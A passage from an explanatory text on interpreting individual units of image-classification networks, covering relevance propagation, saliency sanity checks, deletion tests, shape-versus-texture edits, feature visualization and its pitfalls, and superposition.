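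$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit whose relevance is 4, they receive relevance of 3 and 1. Apart from any share that goes to constants, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5, they sum to 1, and a relevance of 4 becomes 24 and −20. A common variant avoids this by counting only positive weights, but it ignores everything that suppresses the unit. Without such changes, Shrikumar and colleagues report, LRP gives the same map as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, so agreement between the two maps is not independent evidence that either is right. LRP also fails on the two eyes. Because $h$ is 0, it receives no relevance to pass on to the pixels, and all of it goes to the constant.

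*Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) starts from a class instead of the unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* runs LRP from the class score down to the unit's layer, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same masking to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. The map shows which bases contribute through the unit to the prediction for a given cell type, and repeating the calculation for each cell type shows whether the unit plays the same role in all of them.

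Below the unit's layer, CRP does the same calculation as LRP started directly from the unit. The two maps differ only in the starting relevance of each position in the unit's activation map. LRP uses the activation at that position, while CRP uses the position's share of the class score. If only one position is active, the maps have the same pattern, though perhaps at a different scale or with the opposite sign. If several are active, the CRP map gives more weight to those that supported the class. LRP started from the unit is therefore better for describing the unit, and CRP is better for explaining a classification.

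*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that the scale of the starting relevance does not affect a heatmap or the ranking of pixels. It does matter when comparing images, because an image in which the unit hardly mattered can still produce a bright map.

One CRP example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. A map for the whole class marks the bird's head but doesn't show whether the network used the eye, the red stripe or the shape of either. Separate maps for the most relevant units locate "black eyes" and "red spot" units on the head and two "dots" units on the torso. The "red spot" unit is also the second most relevant in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe. The names come from looking at each unit's reference images with everything outside the marked region hidden, so a unit's heatmap can improve its top images as well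 as explain them.

CRP can also attribute a unit's relevance to the units below it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, it attributed much of the relevance of a VGG-16 unit named "animal on branch" to lower units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This is evidence that the unit used both the branch and the bird in this photograph. A single heatmap covering both would not have separated them.

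### Pixels that drive a unit and pixels it uses

The distinction between a unit's causes and its effects is central to Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Alongside the receptive field, they use a second term from neuroscience, the *projective field*, for how a unit affects the output. For the value $h_p$ of a unit at position $p$, a class score $y$ and a pixel $x_i$, they multiply two effects:

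$$A_i = \sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_p}\,\frac{\partial h_p}{\partial x_i}$$

The first factor describes how the unit affects the class score, and the second describes what activates the unit. Multiplying $A_i$ by the pixel's value gives the pixel's contribution through that unit.

Suppose a fur unit has an activation of 20 over a dog and 15 over a woolly cushion. If raising the activation by 1 adds 0.5 to the "dog" score at the dog and subtracts 0.1 at the cushion, the unit contributes 10 to the score at the dog and −1.5 at the cushion. A map of what activates the unit should mark both objects, but a map of its contributions to the "dog" score will mark mainly the dog. Someone who named the unit from the second map might conclude that it doesn't respond to wool.

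Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps to measure how much units in ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were. Some strongly active units lowered the score. In early layers, units with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relationship weakened with depth.

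The paper then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the contributions as combinations of a few recurring groups of units, and mapped each group back to the pixels. Two groups associated with the class "violin" marked things like shiny wood and hands, including in photographs from other classes. These maps describe groups rather than single units, and the paper shows only a handful of them. They also use gradient times input for the last step, so they share its weaknesses. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had already applied the idea of integrated gradients to the effect that passes through a hidden unit, which avoids the saturation problem.

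### Maps from networks with random weights

A map that marks a dog's face looks convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on a trained network's weights by replacing the weights with random numbers. They started with the last layer of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and worked down in 17 stages until they had replaced all the learned weights. If a map still looks the same at the end, it can't be showing what the network learned.

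The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation barely changed at any stage. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco in a photograph stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the size of each value would have missed this change.

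The outline appears because both methods end by multiplying by the image. Even random gradients produce a faint copy of the photograph when multiplied by it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this step and found that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT then responded to the random weights. This supports Hussain and Uludag's decision to omit the factor, as long as the values don't need to add up. LRP has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows an LRP map of a bird in VGG-16 that persists through several stages of randomisation.

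Guided backpropagation tends to redraw the edges in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which has no training. They also used a network with a single 3 × 3 filter to show how edges can appear without learning. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie and others had separately shown that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input. This casts some doubt on the reconstructions by Zeiler and Fergus, though not on their occlusion tests.

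Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed the conclusion about guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object in the middle, so the correct map and a map from a random network may both mark that object. They combined pairs of photographs into single images, such as an espresso beside a baboon, divided the classes into two groups, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Maps from a random network marked both halves of the image. After training, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso.

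The reply shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it does so for an ordinary photograph with one central object, which is what most top images are. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too easy to distinguish between methods. Their pairs suggest a more useful check for a hidden unit, which is to place one of its top images beside a photograph that barely activates it, take the unit's mean activation as the target, and see whether the map stays on the top image's side.

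Randomising weights can also test attribution methods on hidden units, but only the weights of the unit itself and of the layers below it affect its map. Starting at the top of the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would leave the map unchanged for many stages and make any method appear to fail the test.

People may also gain less from these maps than they expect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews two experiments in which people saw heatmaps and then predicted a network's behaviour. The heatmaps did not help in one experiment and helped only weakly in the other. Both experiments concerned a network's outputs. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

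### Eight units with almost the same map

An attribution method can be sensitive to randomizing the network's weights and still fail to distinguish one unit from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested LRP on a photograph full of toy animals, which VGG-16 classified as a toyshop. The LRP maps for eight active units in the network's first fully connected layer were almost identical.

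Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity between units' maps to the route that relevance takes. Relevance can pass only through ReLUs that were active and, in each pooling step, only to the position with the highest value. The photograph determines this route, so the route is the same whichever unit the calculation starts from. The units' different weights change the amounts slightly but hardly change the pattern. Maps for different classes had the same problem. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class showed both animals.

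Their solution is *contrastive* relevance. They calculate the usual map $R$, then reverse the sign of every weight leading directly into the unit, start with the same amount of relevance, and calculate a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$. The final map is

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

Because this version of LRP follows only positive weights, the first map traces what excites the unit and the second traces what would suppress it. Both maps have the same total, so the second can be subtracted from the first. If three pixels have values of 5, 4 and 3 in the first map and 5, 1 and 4 in the second, the result is 0, 3 and 0, with negative values set to zero. The first pixel has the highest value of the three in the first map but ends up at 0 because it contributes equally to exciting and suppressing the unit.

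After subtraction, the eight units' maps marked a lion, a gorilla, a monkey, an elephant's eye, a bird, a panda and, for two units, a tiger. Before subtraction, any of the maps could have suggested that its unit responded to toys in general.

This result came from one photograph and from units in a fully connected layer, where every unit can use the whole image. A convolutional unit's map at one position is confined to its receptive field. But all the units of the same width in a mixed4c branch share that field, and their relevance passes through the same active ReLUs, so their maps may well look alike. Drawing maps for a few other active units at the same position is an easy way to check. Gu and colleagues also warn that zero padding in GoogLeNet's layers distorted its maps, which is a reason to distrust bright borders in maps of InceptionV1.

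### Deleting the marked pixels

The most direct check on any of these maps is to delete the pixels it marks and measure the unit's activation again. Gu and colleagues did this for their eight units, replacing a 9 × 9 patch around the brightest point of each unit's contrastive map with the dataset's average colours at that location. A unit's activation usually fell most when they deleted its own patch, and sometimes the unit stopped responding. The two tiger units had the same patch, so the test could not distinguish them.

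They also deleted one patch per image across the ImageNet validation set and recorded the average drop in the score of the correct class:

| Method that chose the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On VGG-16, guided backpropagation did best, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. These results are compatible because the strongest edges in a photograph often belong to the main object, so deleting one lowers the score for that object. Deleting it would probably lower the activations of many other units too, so a deletion test for a unit should also measure at least one other unit.

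For a mid-level unit, the test could go as follows:

1. Record the unit's activation at a fixed position, and that of another active unit at the same position.
2. Draw a map for each unit.
3. Delete the highest-ranked 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of pixels in each map, using at least two different fills.
4. Measure both units after each deletion.
5. Repeat the deletions with randomly placed patches of the same total area inside the receptive field.

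With invented numbers, the results at 5% might be:

| Deleted pixels | Muzzle unit | Collar unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 |
| Marked for the muzzle unit | 9 | 27 |
| Marked for the collar unit | 37 | 6 |
| Random patches | 35 | 26 |

Here each map highlights pixels that affect its own unit but barely affect the other. If deleting either set of pixels had lowered both units' activations by the same proportion, the maps would have shown where the dog is but not what distinguishes the two units.

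Deleting in stages is important when one feature can substitute for another. In the example of the two eyes, a single patch over one eye would leave the activation at 1 and make a correct map look wrong, while deleting both marked eyes lowers it to 0. When a unit needs several features together, an incomplete map can pass the test. If a map marks only the dog and misses the leash, deleting the dog still lowers the activation to 0. We can catch this by keeping the marked pixels and deleting everything else, because a unit that needs the leash will then be inactive. However, this reversed test removes far more of the photograph, so a unit that stays active is good evidence for the map, but one that becomes inactive may only be responding to the damage.

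## Telling shape, texture and colour apart

A heatmap can mark a dog's muzzle and pass the deletion test without showing which property of the muzzle activates the unit. The outline, fur texture and brown colour are all in the same pixels, so deleting those pixels removes all three. To separate them, we have to change one property and keep the others the same.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, so the shape of a muzzle includes the edges of the nose as well as the silhouette. It defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur in which each patch has about the same mix of light and dark hairs.

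### Editing the marked region

The table below illustrates what we would expect from three imaginary units, each of which responds to only one property of the muzzle.

| Edit to the photograph | Outline unit | Fur unit | Brown unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle cropped onto a plain ground | high | high | high |
| Background changed to a street | high | high | high |
| Colour removed | high | high | low |
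| Hue rotated from brown to green | high | high | low |
| Muzzle cut into small squares and shuffled | low | high | high |
| Fur smoothed, strong edges kept | high | low | high |
| Muzzle reduced to a brown silhouette | high | low | high |
| Muzzle reduced to a grey silhouette | high | low | low |

We can use the plain ground and the street to check the heatmap, though not to tell the three units apart. If the activation is lower without the lawn, the heatmap left out part of the cause.

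Removing one property at a time shows whether the unit needs it. If a unit needs brown fur, its activation would fall when we remove the colour or smooth the fur, but not when we shuffle the squares. If either the fur or the outline is enough to activate the unit, we have to shuffle and smooth at the same time to lower the activation, as we had to cover both eyes in the earlier example. The grey silhouette keeps only the outline, so a unit that still responds to it needs neither fur nor colour. A low activation is harder to interpret, because the silhouette also loses the edges of the nose, which the unit may need.

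Real edits are less clean than those in the table. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of several edits on 800 ImageNet photographs. Cutting an image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares lowered their score for edge structure to 18% of its original value and left the texture score unchanged. A bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges, preserved 80% of the edge structure but also 52% of the texture. Gaussian blur preserved less texture (35%) but also less edge structure (66%). A unit that responds purely to fur texture might therefore lose only part of its activation after bilateral filtering.

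The size of the squares matters too. In a 224-pixel image, a 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide, large enough to contain a dog's whole nose. A unit that responds to the nose's outline could then still activate after the shuffle and look like a fur unit. Much smaller squares avoid this, but they add many straight seams that some units may respond to. Recording the highest activation anywhere on the muzzle also makes sense, since shuffling can move the patch of fur that most activates the unit away from the location of the original peak.

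### Do networks mostly use texture?

The 2018 paper used style transfer, which repaints one object with the texture of another, to make images such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. ImageNet networks tended to label these images by texture, while people tended to label them by shape. If the networks relied only on texture, we might expect most units that seem to detect muzzles to be detecting fur.

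Burgert and colleagues dispute this. They point out that the "texture" in these images also included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. Participants also chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

In their own tests, Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after bilateral filtering and 83% after a 3 × 3 shuffle, but only 28% after a 6 × 6 shuffle, where people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of parts. The 80% probably understates the importance of texture, because the filter removes only about half of the texture. But the large drop after the 6 × 6 shuffle, which preserves texture, is hard to explain if the network mostly uses texture. Training also matters, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe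 kept 62% after the same shuffle.

These results are for whole networks, and individual units may differ. A single number can summarise the comparison for one unit. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025), which models neurons in a mid-level area of the visual cortex, uses an index from −1 to 1. Positive values mean that a neuron prefers an object, and negative values mean that it prefers a scrambled texture. For a convolutional unit, one index with this range is

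$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{a_{\text{object}} - a_{\text{texture}}}{a_{\text{object}} + a_{\text{texture}}}$$

If the muzzle gives an activation of 30 and its scrambled version gives 10, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. This would suggest that the unit doesn't respond only to fur, though it may still need fur as well as the outline.

### Optimising an image from noise

Every edit tests a property that somebody has already thought of. Feature visualization can suggest others, because it starts from random noise and lets the network determine how the image changes. It uses the same gradient as pixel attribution, but adds it to the image instead of drawing it as a map:

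$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. For the unit that computes $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, each step changes the first pixel six times as much as the second. This procedure is called *gradient ascent*. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

Without further constraints, gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but think that strides and pooling are an important part of the cause, since both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add some form of *regularisation*, which favours more natural images. There are three main kinds:

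- A penalty on high frequencies, or a blur at each step, suppresses fine noise. It also suppresses genuine edges.
- Random transformations, applied before each step, favour patterns that survive small changes. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees.
- A learned prior, such as an image generator, keeps the result close to real photographs. It may then be unclear which details came from the unit and which from the generator.

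The method used to make a generated image look natural can affect whether a unit seems to respond to shape or texture. For a unit that responds to fur, a strong penalty on high frequencies could remove the hairs and leave only brown blobs, while a generator trained on photographs could add a dog around the fur. *VITAL* (2025) instead makes the image's activations in several layers match their distribution in real reference images. The result should look more natural, but if the reference images all show dogs on lawns, it may include a lawn even when the unit responds only to fur.

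The colours in an optimised image may add little to the activation. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, a greyscale image reached a predicted activation of 0.339 and a colour one 0.343, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The colour image had a pink and teal tint and a fine overlay, which Bladon and Bent attribute to the extra freedom the optimiser has in colour. For a convolutional unit, repeating the optimisation in greyscale would show whether the colours in its image matter.

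### The dog-fur unit

One optimised image usually shows only one kind of thing that activates a unit. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image, it first calculates how strongly each pair of units in a layer, $c$ and $d$, is active at the same positions:

$$G_{cd} = \sum_{i,j} a_c(i,j)\, a_d(i,j)$$

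It then compares the resulting tables of numbers for every pair of images, $p$ and $q$, and adds up their similarities with a minus sign:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{G_p \cdot G_q}{\|G_p\|\,\|G_q\|}$$

The optimiser maximises this term along with the unit's activation. Since $G$ sums over all positions, it records which units are active together but not where. $G$ comes from style transfer and describes an image's texture more than its layout.

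For unit 143 in mixed4a, for example, the first optimised image showed eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images with the diversity term, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit could therefore activate without eyes or the curve of a head, so fur was a better description. The top images, which included a fur-like spoon, were broadly consistent with this.

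The unit's response to the spoon shows that it doesn't need a dog, but the spoon resembled fur in both texture and colour, so it doesn't show which of the two matters. Testing a greyscale version of the spoon and a smoothed version would help separate them. The varied images are slight evidence for texture, because they stayed furry even though the diversity term rewards differences in texture.

The diversity term can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that pushing the images to differ can add unrelated details, including eyes. An eye in one of these images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. An image without eyes that still activates the unit strongly is much better evidence that the unit doesn't need them.

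### Texture units and shape units

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used varied images to distinguish texture detectors from shape detectors in VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. They optimised a set of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximise

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

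where $P$ measures how natural an image is and $d$ is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. They used the smallest distance because a large average can hide duplicates. If a unit accepts a striped pattern at any position, the average is highest when half the images show the stripes in one position and half show them in the opposite one. Maximising the smallest distance spreads the images over all the positions. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

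Unit 13 in the layer conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. The position and angle of the lines made no difference, but their spacing did, so Cadena and colleagues called the unit a texture detector. Unit 22 responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. It responded to the pattern in various sizes and colours but was sensitive to position, which made it a shape detector. Most units fell between these extremes.

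They also measured the difference by optimising an image twice as large as the unit's receptive field so that every crop would activate the unit. This worked for texture detectors, because any part of a texture is as good as another, but not for shape detectors, which need certain parts in certain places. The same test should work for mid-level units. A fur detector could respond to crops from anywhere in a sheet of fur, but a muzzle detector could not be satisfied in the same way, because no image has a complete muzzle in every crop.

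The distinction depends on the network. Units in a network with VGG-19's architecture but random weights tolerated much less variation than those in the trained VGG-19, so training produced the tolerance. ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 but had far fewer units whose responses didn't depend on a texture's position.

### Exaggerating what is in a photograph

An optimised image may look nothing like the photograph we want to explain. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start gradient ascent from that photograph, $x_0$, and penalise changes that would make the network process it very differently:

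$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\|$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations in an early layer. If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. Measuring the distance in pixels instead of activations produces faint patterns across the whole image, while measuring it in a late layer allows distortions.

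With a suitable setting, the method exaggerates details already in the image. If the image is a photograph of a muzzle, longer and denser hairs would suggest that the unit responds to fur, and a sharper nose would suggest that it responds to the nose's edges. These are hypotheses to test by editing the image, since the optimiser may change several properties at once.

The changes can also mislead. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated "schoolbus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed a great deal, even though the original photograph strongly suppressed that class score. A viewer might think the network had found bus-like features in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that is already close to ideal for a unit barely changes. Hamblin and colleagues therefore use an attribution map as an opacity mask, so that the changes show only where the original photograph supports the activation.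 They scale the map's values across many photographs rather than within one, so that an image with no relevant pixels has no bright region.

*MACO*, which Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, also combines optimisation with attribution, but starts from noise. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

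$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together to make an image. Natural images contain little fine detail compared with coarse structure, so the optimiser can't fill the picture with high-frequency noise. The method needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

MACO averages each pixel's gradient over all the optimisation steps and uses the result as a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image the activation hardly depended on. Fel and colleagues report that other classifiers recognised MACO's images of classes much more often than those made with the *Feature Visualization* method. When the images were optimised on a ResNet, VGG-16 named the intended class for 90% of MACO's images and 20% of the others.

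Those scores are for output classes, and a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. The fixed magnitudes may be a particular problem for textures. A unit that responds only to very fine fur, or to completely smooth surfaces, would be activated most by an image with unusual magnitudes, which MACO doesn't allow. Fel and colleagues say that an informative visualization may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

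### Drawing the stimulus

Researchers can draw test images of simple shapes and control every property exactly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this in *Curve Detectors* for ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b. Many of the images that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. To see what the unit used in each photograph, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by their weights into the unit. The images they then optimised for the results showed curves.

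They then drew curves and varied the orientation and radius. Some of these plain drawings raised unit 379's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They also drew angles, to test whether the unit responded to any shape with the right orientation. It responded most strongly when an angle most resembled its preferred curve, and its activation rose as the corner became rounder.

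A *tuning curve* plots a unit's activation as one property changes. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated images that activated the curve units, each unit's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation. As one unit became less active, the next became more active. There were some gaps between the units' preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same tests to features from a sparse autoencoder and found curve detectors in those gaps. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes hand-built curve units that responded to drawn curves in much the same way as the network's own units.

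Drawings have weaknesses too. Barely visible changes in a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations, so one drawing per condition is not enough. In drawings, unit 406 in mixed4a seemed to detect an upward-facing curve, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

A muzzle is harder to draw than a curve, but the same approach applies. We could make one series of muzzles that changes gradually from smooth to furry and another from grey to brown, then plot a tuning curve for each. An image generator might help, as in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, which generates images of a proposed concept and counts how often the unit activates. But a prompt for "a dog's muzzle" would again produce fur, brown and an outline together, so we would need to vary each property separately.

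### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

An optimised image might also be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this was true. They started with two InceptionV1 output units, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from optimised images. Then they added a unit that copied the feather unit when the classifier detected a photograph and the doughnut unit when it detected an optimised image. The added unit responded to photographs of feathers, but the image optimised to activate it showed a doughnut.

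The classifier distinguished optimised images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy. Manipulating the visualisations for the whole output layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could also make a unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units in an intermediate layer almost identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. That method needs no classifier, because it relies on optimised images producing much higher activations than photographs do.

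These tricks require someone to alter the network, which is not a realistic worry for the ordinary InceptionV1. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested that network, by optimising an image for each class and comparing its activations in every layer with those of photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes are to each other. The similarity increased only in later layers.

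This is a serious objection to using a visualization to explain how the network recognises an object. It is weaker evidence about mid-level units, because the test covered only output units. A visualization of a class can leave out much of what appears in a photograph, whereas one of a fur unit may need to show only fur. The same comparison would be worth running for a mid-level unit, using the layers below it and photographs that activate it strongly.

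Hamblin and colleagues ran a similar check on feature accentuation. Their altered photographs produced activations closer to those of the class than conventional visualisations did, and on average closer than other photographs of the class did. The method partly guarantees this, because it starts from a photograph and penalises changes to that photograph's activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, isn't enough to guarantee good predictions for other images. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 40, always guessing 20 is never wrong by more than 20, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error without strong assumptions about the unit. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular unit may be much more predictable, but its optimised image can't establish that.

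The usual defence is to compare several methods. Cammarata and colleagues argue that if the methods all give the same result, researchers are unlikely to have missed something big. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining visualizations with real images, and using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. But they note that someone can also manipulate a network's top images, so agreement between the two doesn't guarantee that an interpretation is correct.

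Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could have failed independently. Heatmaps and optimised images both depend on gradients, and the backgrounds of photographs can mislead a person looking at top images. Tests with edited photographs and drawings measure activations without using gradients. If smoothing the fur in photographs of muzzles barely lowers a unit's activation, the unit probably doesn't need fur to respond to muzzles, even if its optimised images show fur.

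## Units that resist description

Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Changing the texture or colour of one of its top images might show what it responds to in a cat, but not what cats have to do with cars. A unit can be hard to describe for at least five reasons:

- It responds to unrelated things. Such a unit is *polysemantic*.
- It responds to one kind of thing with many different appearances. Such a unit is *multifaceted*.
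- It responds to a consistent form that has no everyday name.
- It is one part of a code spread over many units, and means little alone.
- Its top images share something only because of how people put the dataset together.

### The same symptoms from different causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised varied images to activate unit 9 in mixed5a and got several kinds of ball. *Feature Visualization* treats these as a mostly coherent idea, but calls unit 55 a strange mixture.

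The line between the two is less clear than these examples suggest. Nguyen and colleagues optimised images for the output unit for "grocery store" and got rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. A row of fruit looks nothing like a shopfront, and the network classified some of the fruit images as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. We call the unit multifaceted only because the training labels put all these pictures in one class. A mid-level unit has no label, so whether its images belong together depends partly on whether we have a word for them all.

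A unit that responds to a single form can also look like it responds to a mixture if the form has no name. The unit for turtle shells and fretted instruments is an example, if it really responds to ridges. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar unit near the output of ResNet-50, unit 271, which responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. Unit 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a centre. A list of the objects in their top images would make both units sound polysemantic.

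Objects that often appear together in the dataset can also make a unit easy to misinterpret. Another unit that Dreyer and colleagues examined responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the photographs that most activate it also contain vehicles such as aeroplanes and boats. Someone looking at the full photographs might mistake it for a vehicle unit, but the vehicles are there only because people often photograph them in front of a distant line of trees.

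Any of these causes could explain the blurred averages of some VGG-M units, which *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* tentatively links to a distributed code. Averaging cats with car bodies would produce a blur, as would averaging ridges at different angles. We have to look at the crops separately to choose between the explanations.

### Codes spread over several units

An essay from Anthropic, an AI company, points out that "distributed representation" can mean two different things, which it calls *composition* and *superposition*. It uses examples of coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. Suppose a layer has to represent four colours and four shapes, which makes 16 combinations:

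| Code | Units needed | What one unit responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one combination, such as a red triangle |
| Composition | 8 | one colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | an arbitrary half of the combinations |

With composition, a red triangle activates the "red" unit and the "triangle" unit. The code is distributed, but each unit is still easy to describe, since the top images of the "red" unit are all red. The dense code gives each combination its own pattern across four units, each of which is on or off. Four units are enough because they have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. If the patterns are assigned at random, the eight combinations that activate a unit may have neither a colour nor a shape in common. Looking at more top images of that unit would not help, because only the pattern across all four units identifies a combination.

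### Three features in two units

Superposition is the proposal that a layer stores more features than it has units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, give the usual explanation that natural images contain more interpretable features than a network has units. Several units must then jointly represent each feature, and each unit helps represent several features.

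Two units are enough for an example. Suppose that a cat adds 1 to the first unit, books add 1 to the second, and a car adds 1 to both:

| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Books | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and books | 1 | 1 |

The top images for unit 1 show cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic, much like unit 55. Yet the next layer can recover all three features as long as only one is present. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two activations, then

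$$\text{cat} = \max(0,\, u_1 - u_2), \qquad \text{books} = \max(0,\, u_2 - u_1), \qquad \text{car} = \max(0,\, u_1 + u_2 - 1)$$

For a car, these give 0, 0 and 1. The last row of the table shows that a cat beside some books produces the same activations, so the next layer detects a car and misses both the cat and the books.

This mistake matters little if the features are rare. Suppose that 5% of image positions contain a cat, 2% contain books and 5% contain a car, all independently. A cat and books occur together at only 0.1% of positions, so when both units are active, the cause is a car about 98% of the time. A network that stores rare features this way can represent an extra feature with only occasional errors.

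We can treat the two activations as coordinates on a plane, where each feature has a *direction*. The cat's direction is the axis of unit 1, the books' is the axis of unit 2, and the car's is halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. The features interfere because three directions on a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. A layer with 512 units has 512 dimensions, so many directions can be nearly at right angles.

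Superposition also fits the finding by Bau and colleagues that random mixtures of AlexNet's units match fewer concepts than the units themselves. In the example above, unit 1 responds to two of the features, while a direction 20 degrees away responds to all three. The meaningful directions are specific, so we would not expect to find them by mixing units at random.

None of this shows that unit 55 is an example of superposition. Showing that would require finding one direction that responds to cats but not cars, and another that responds to cars but not cats.

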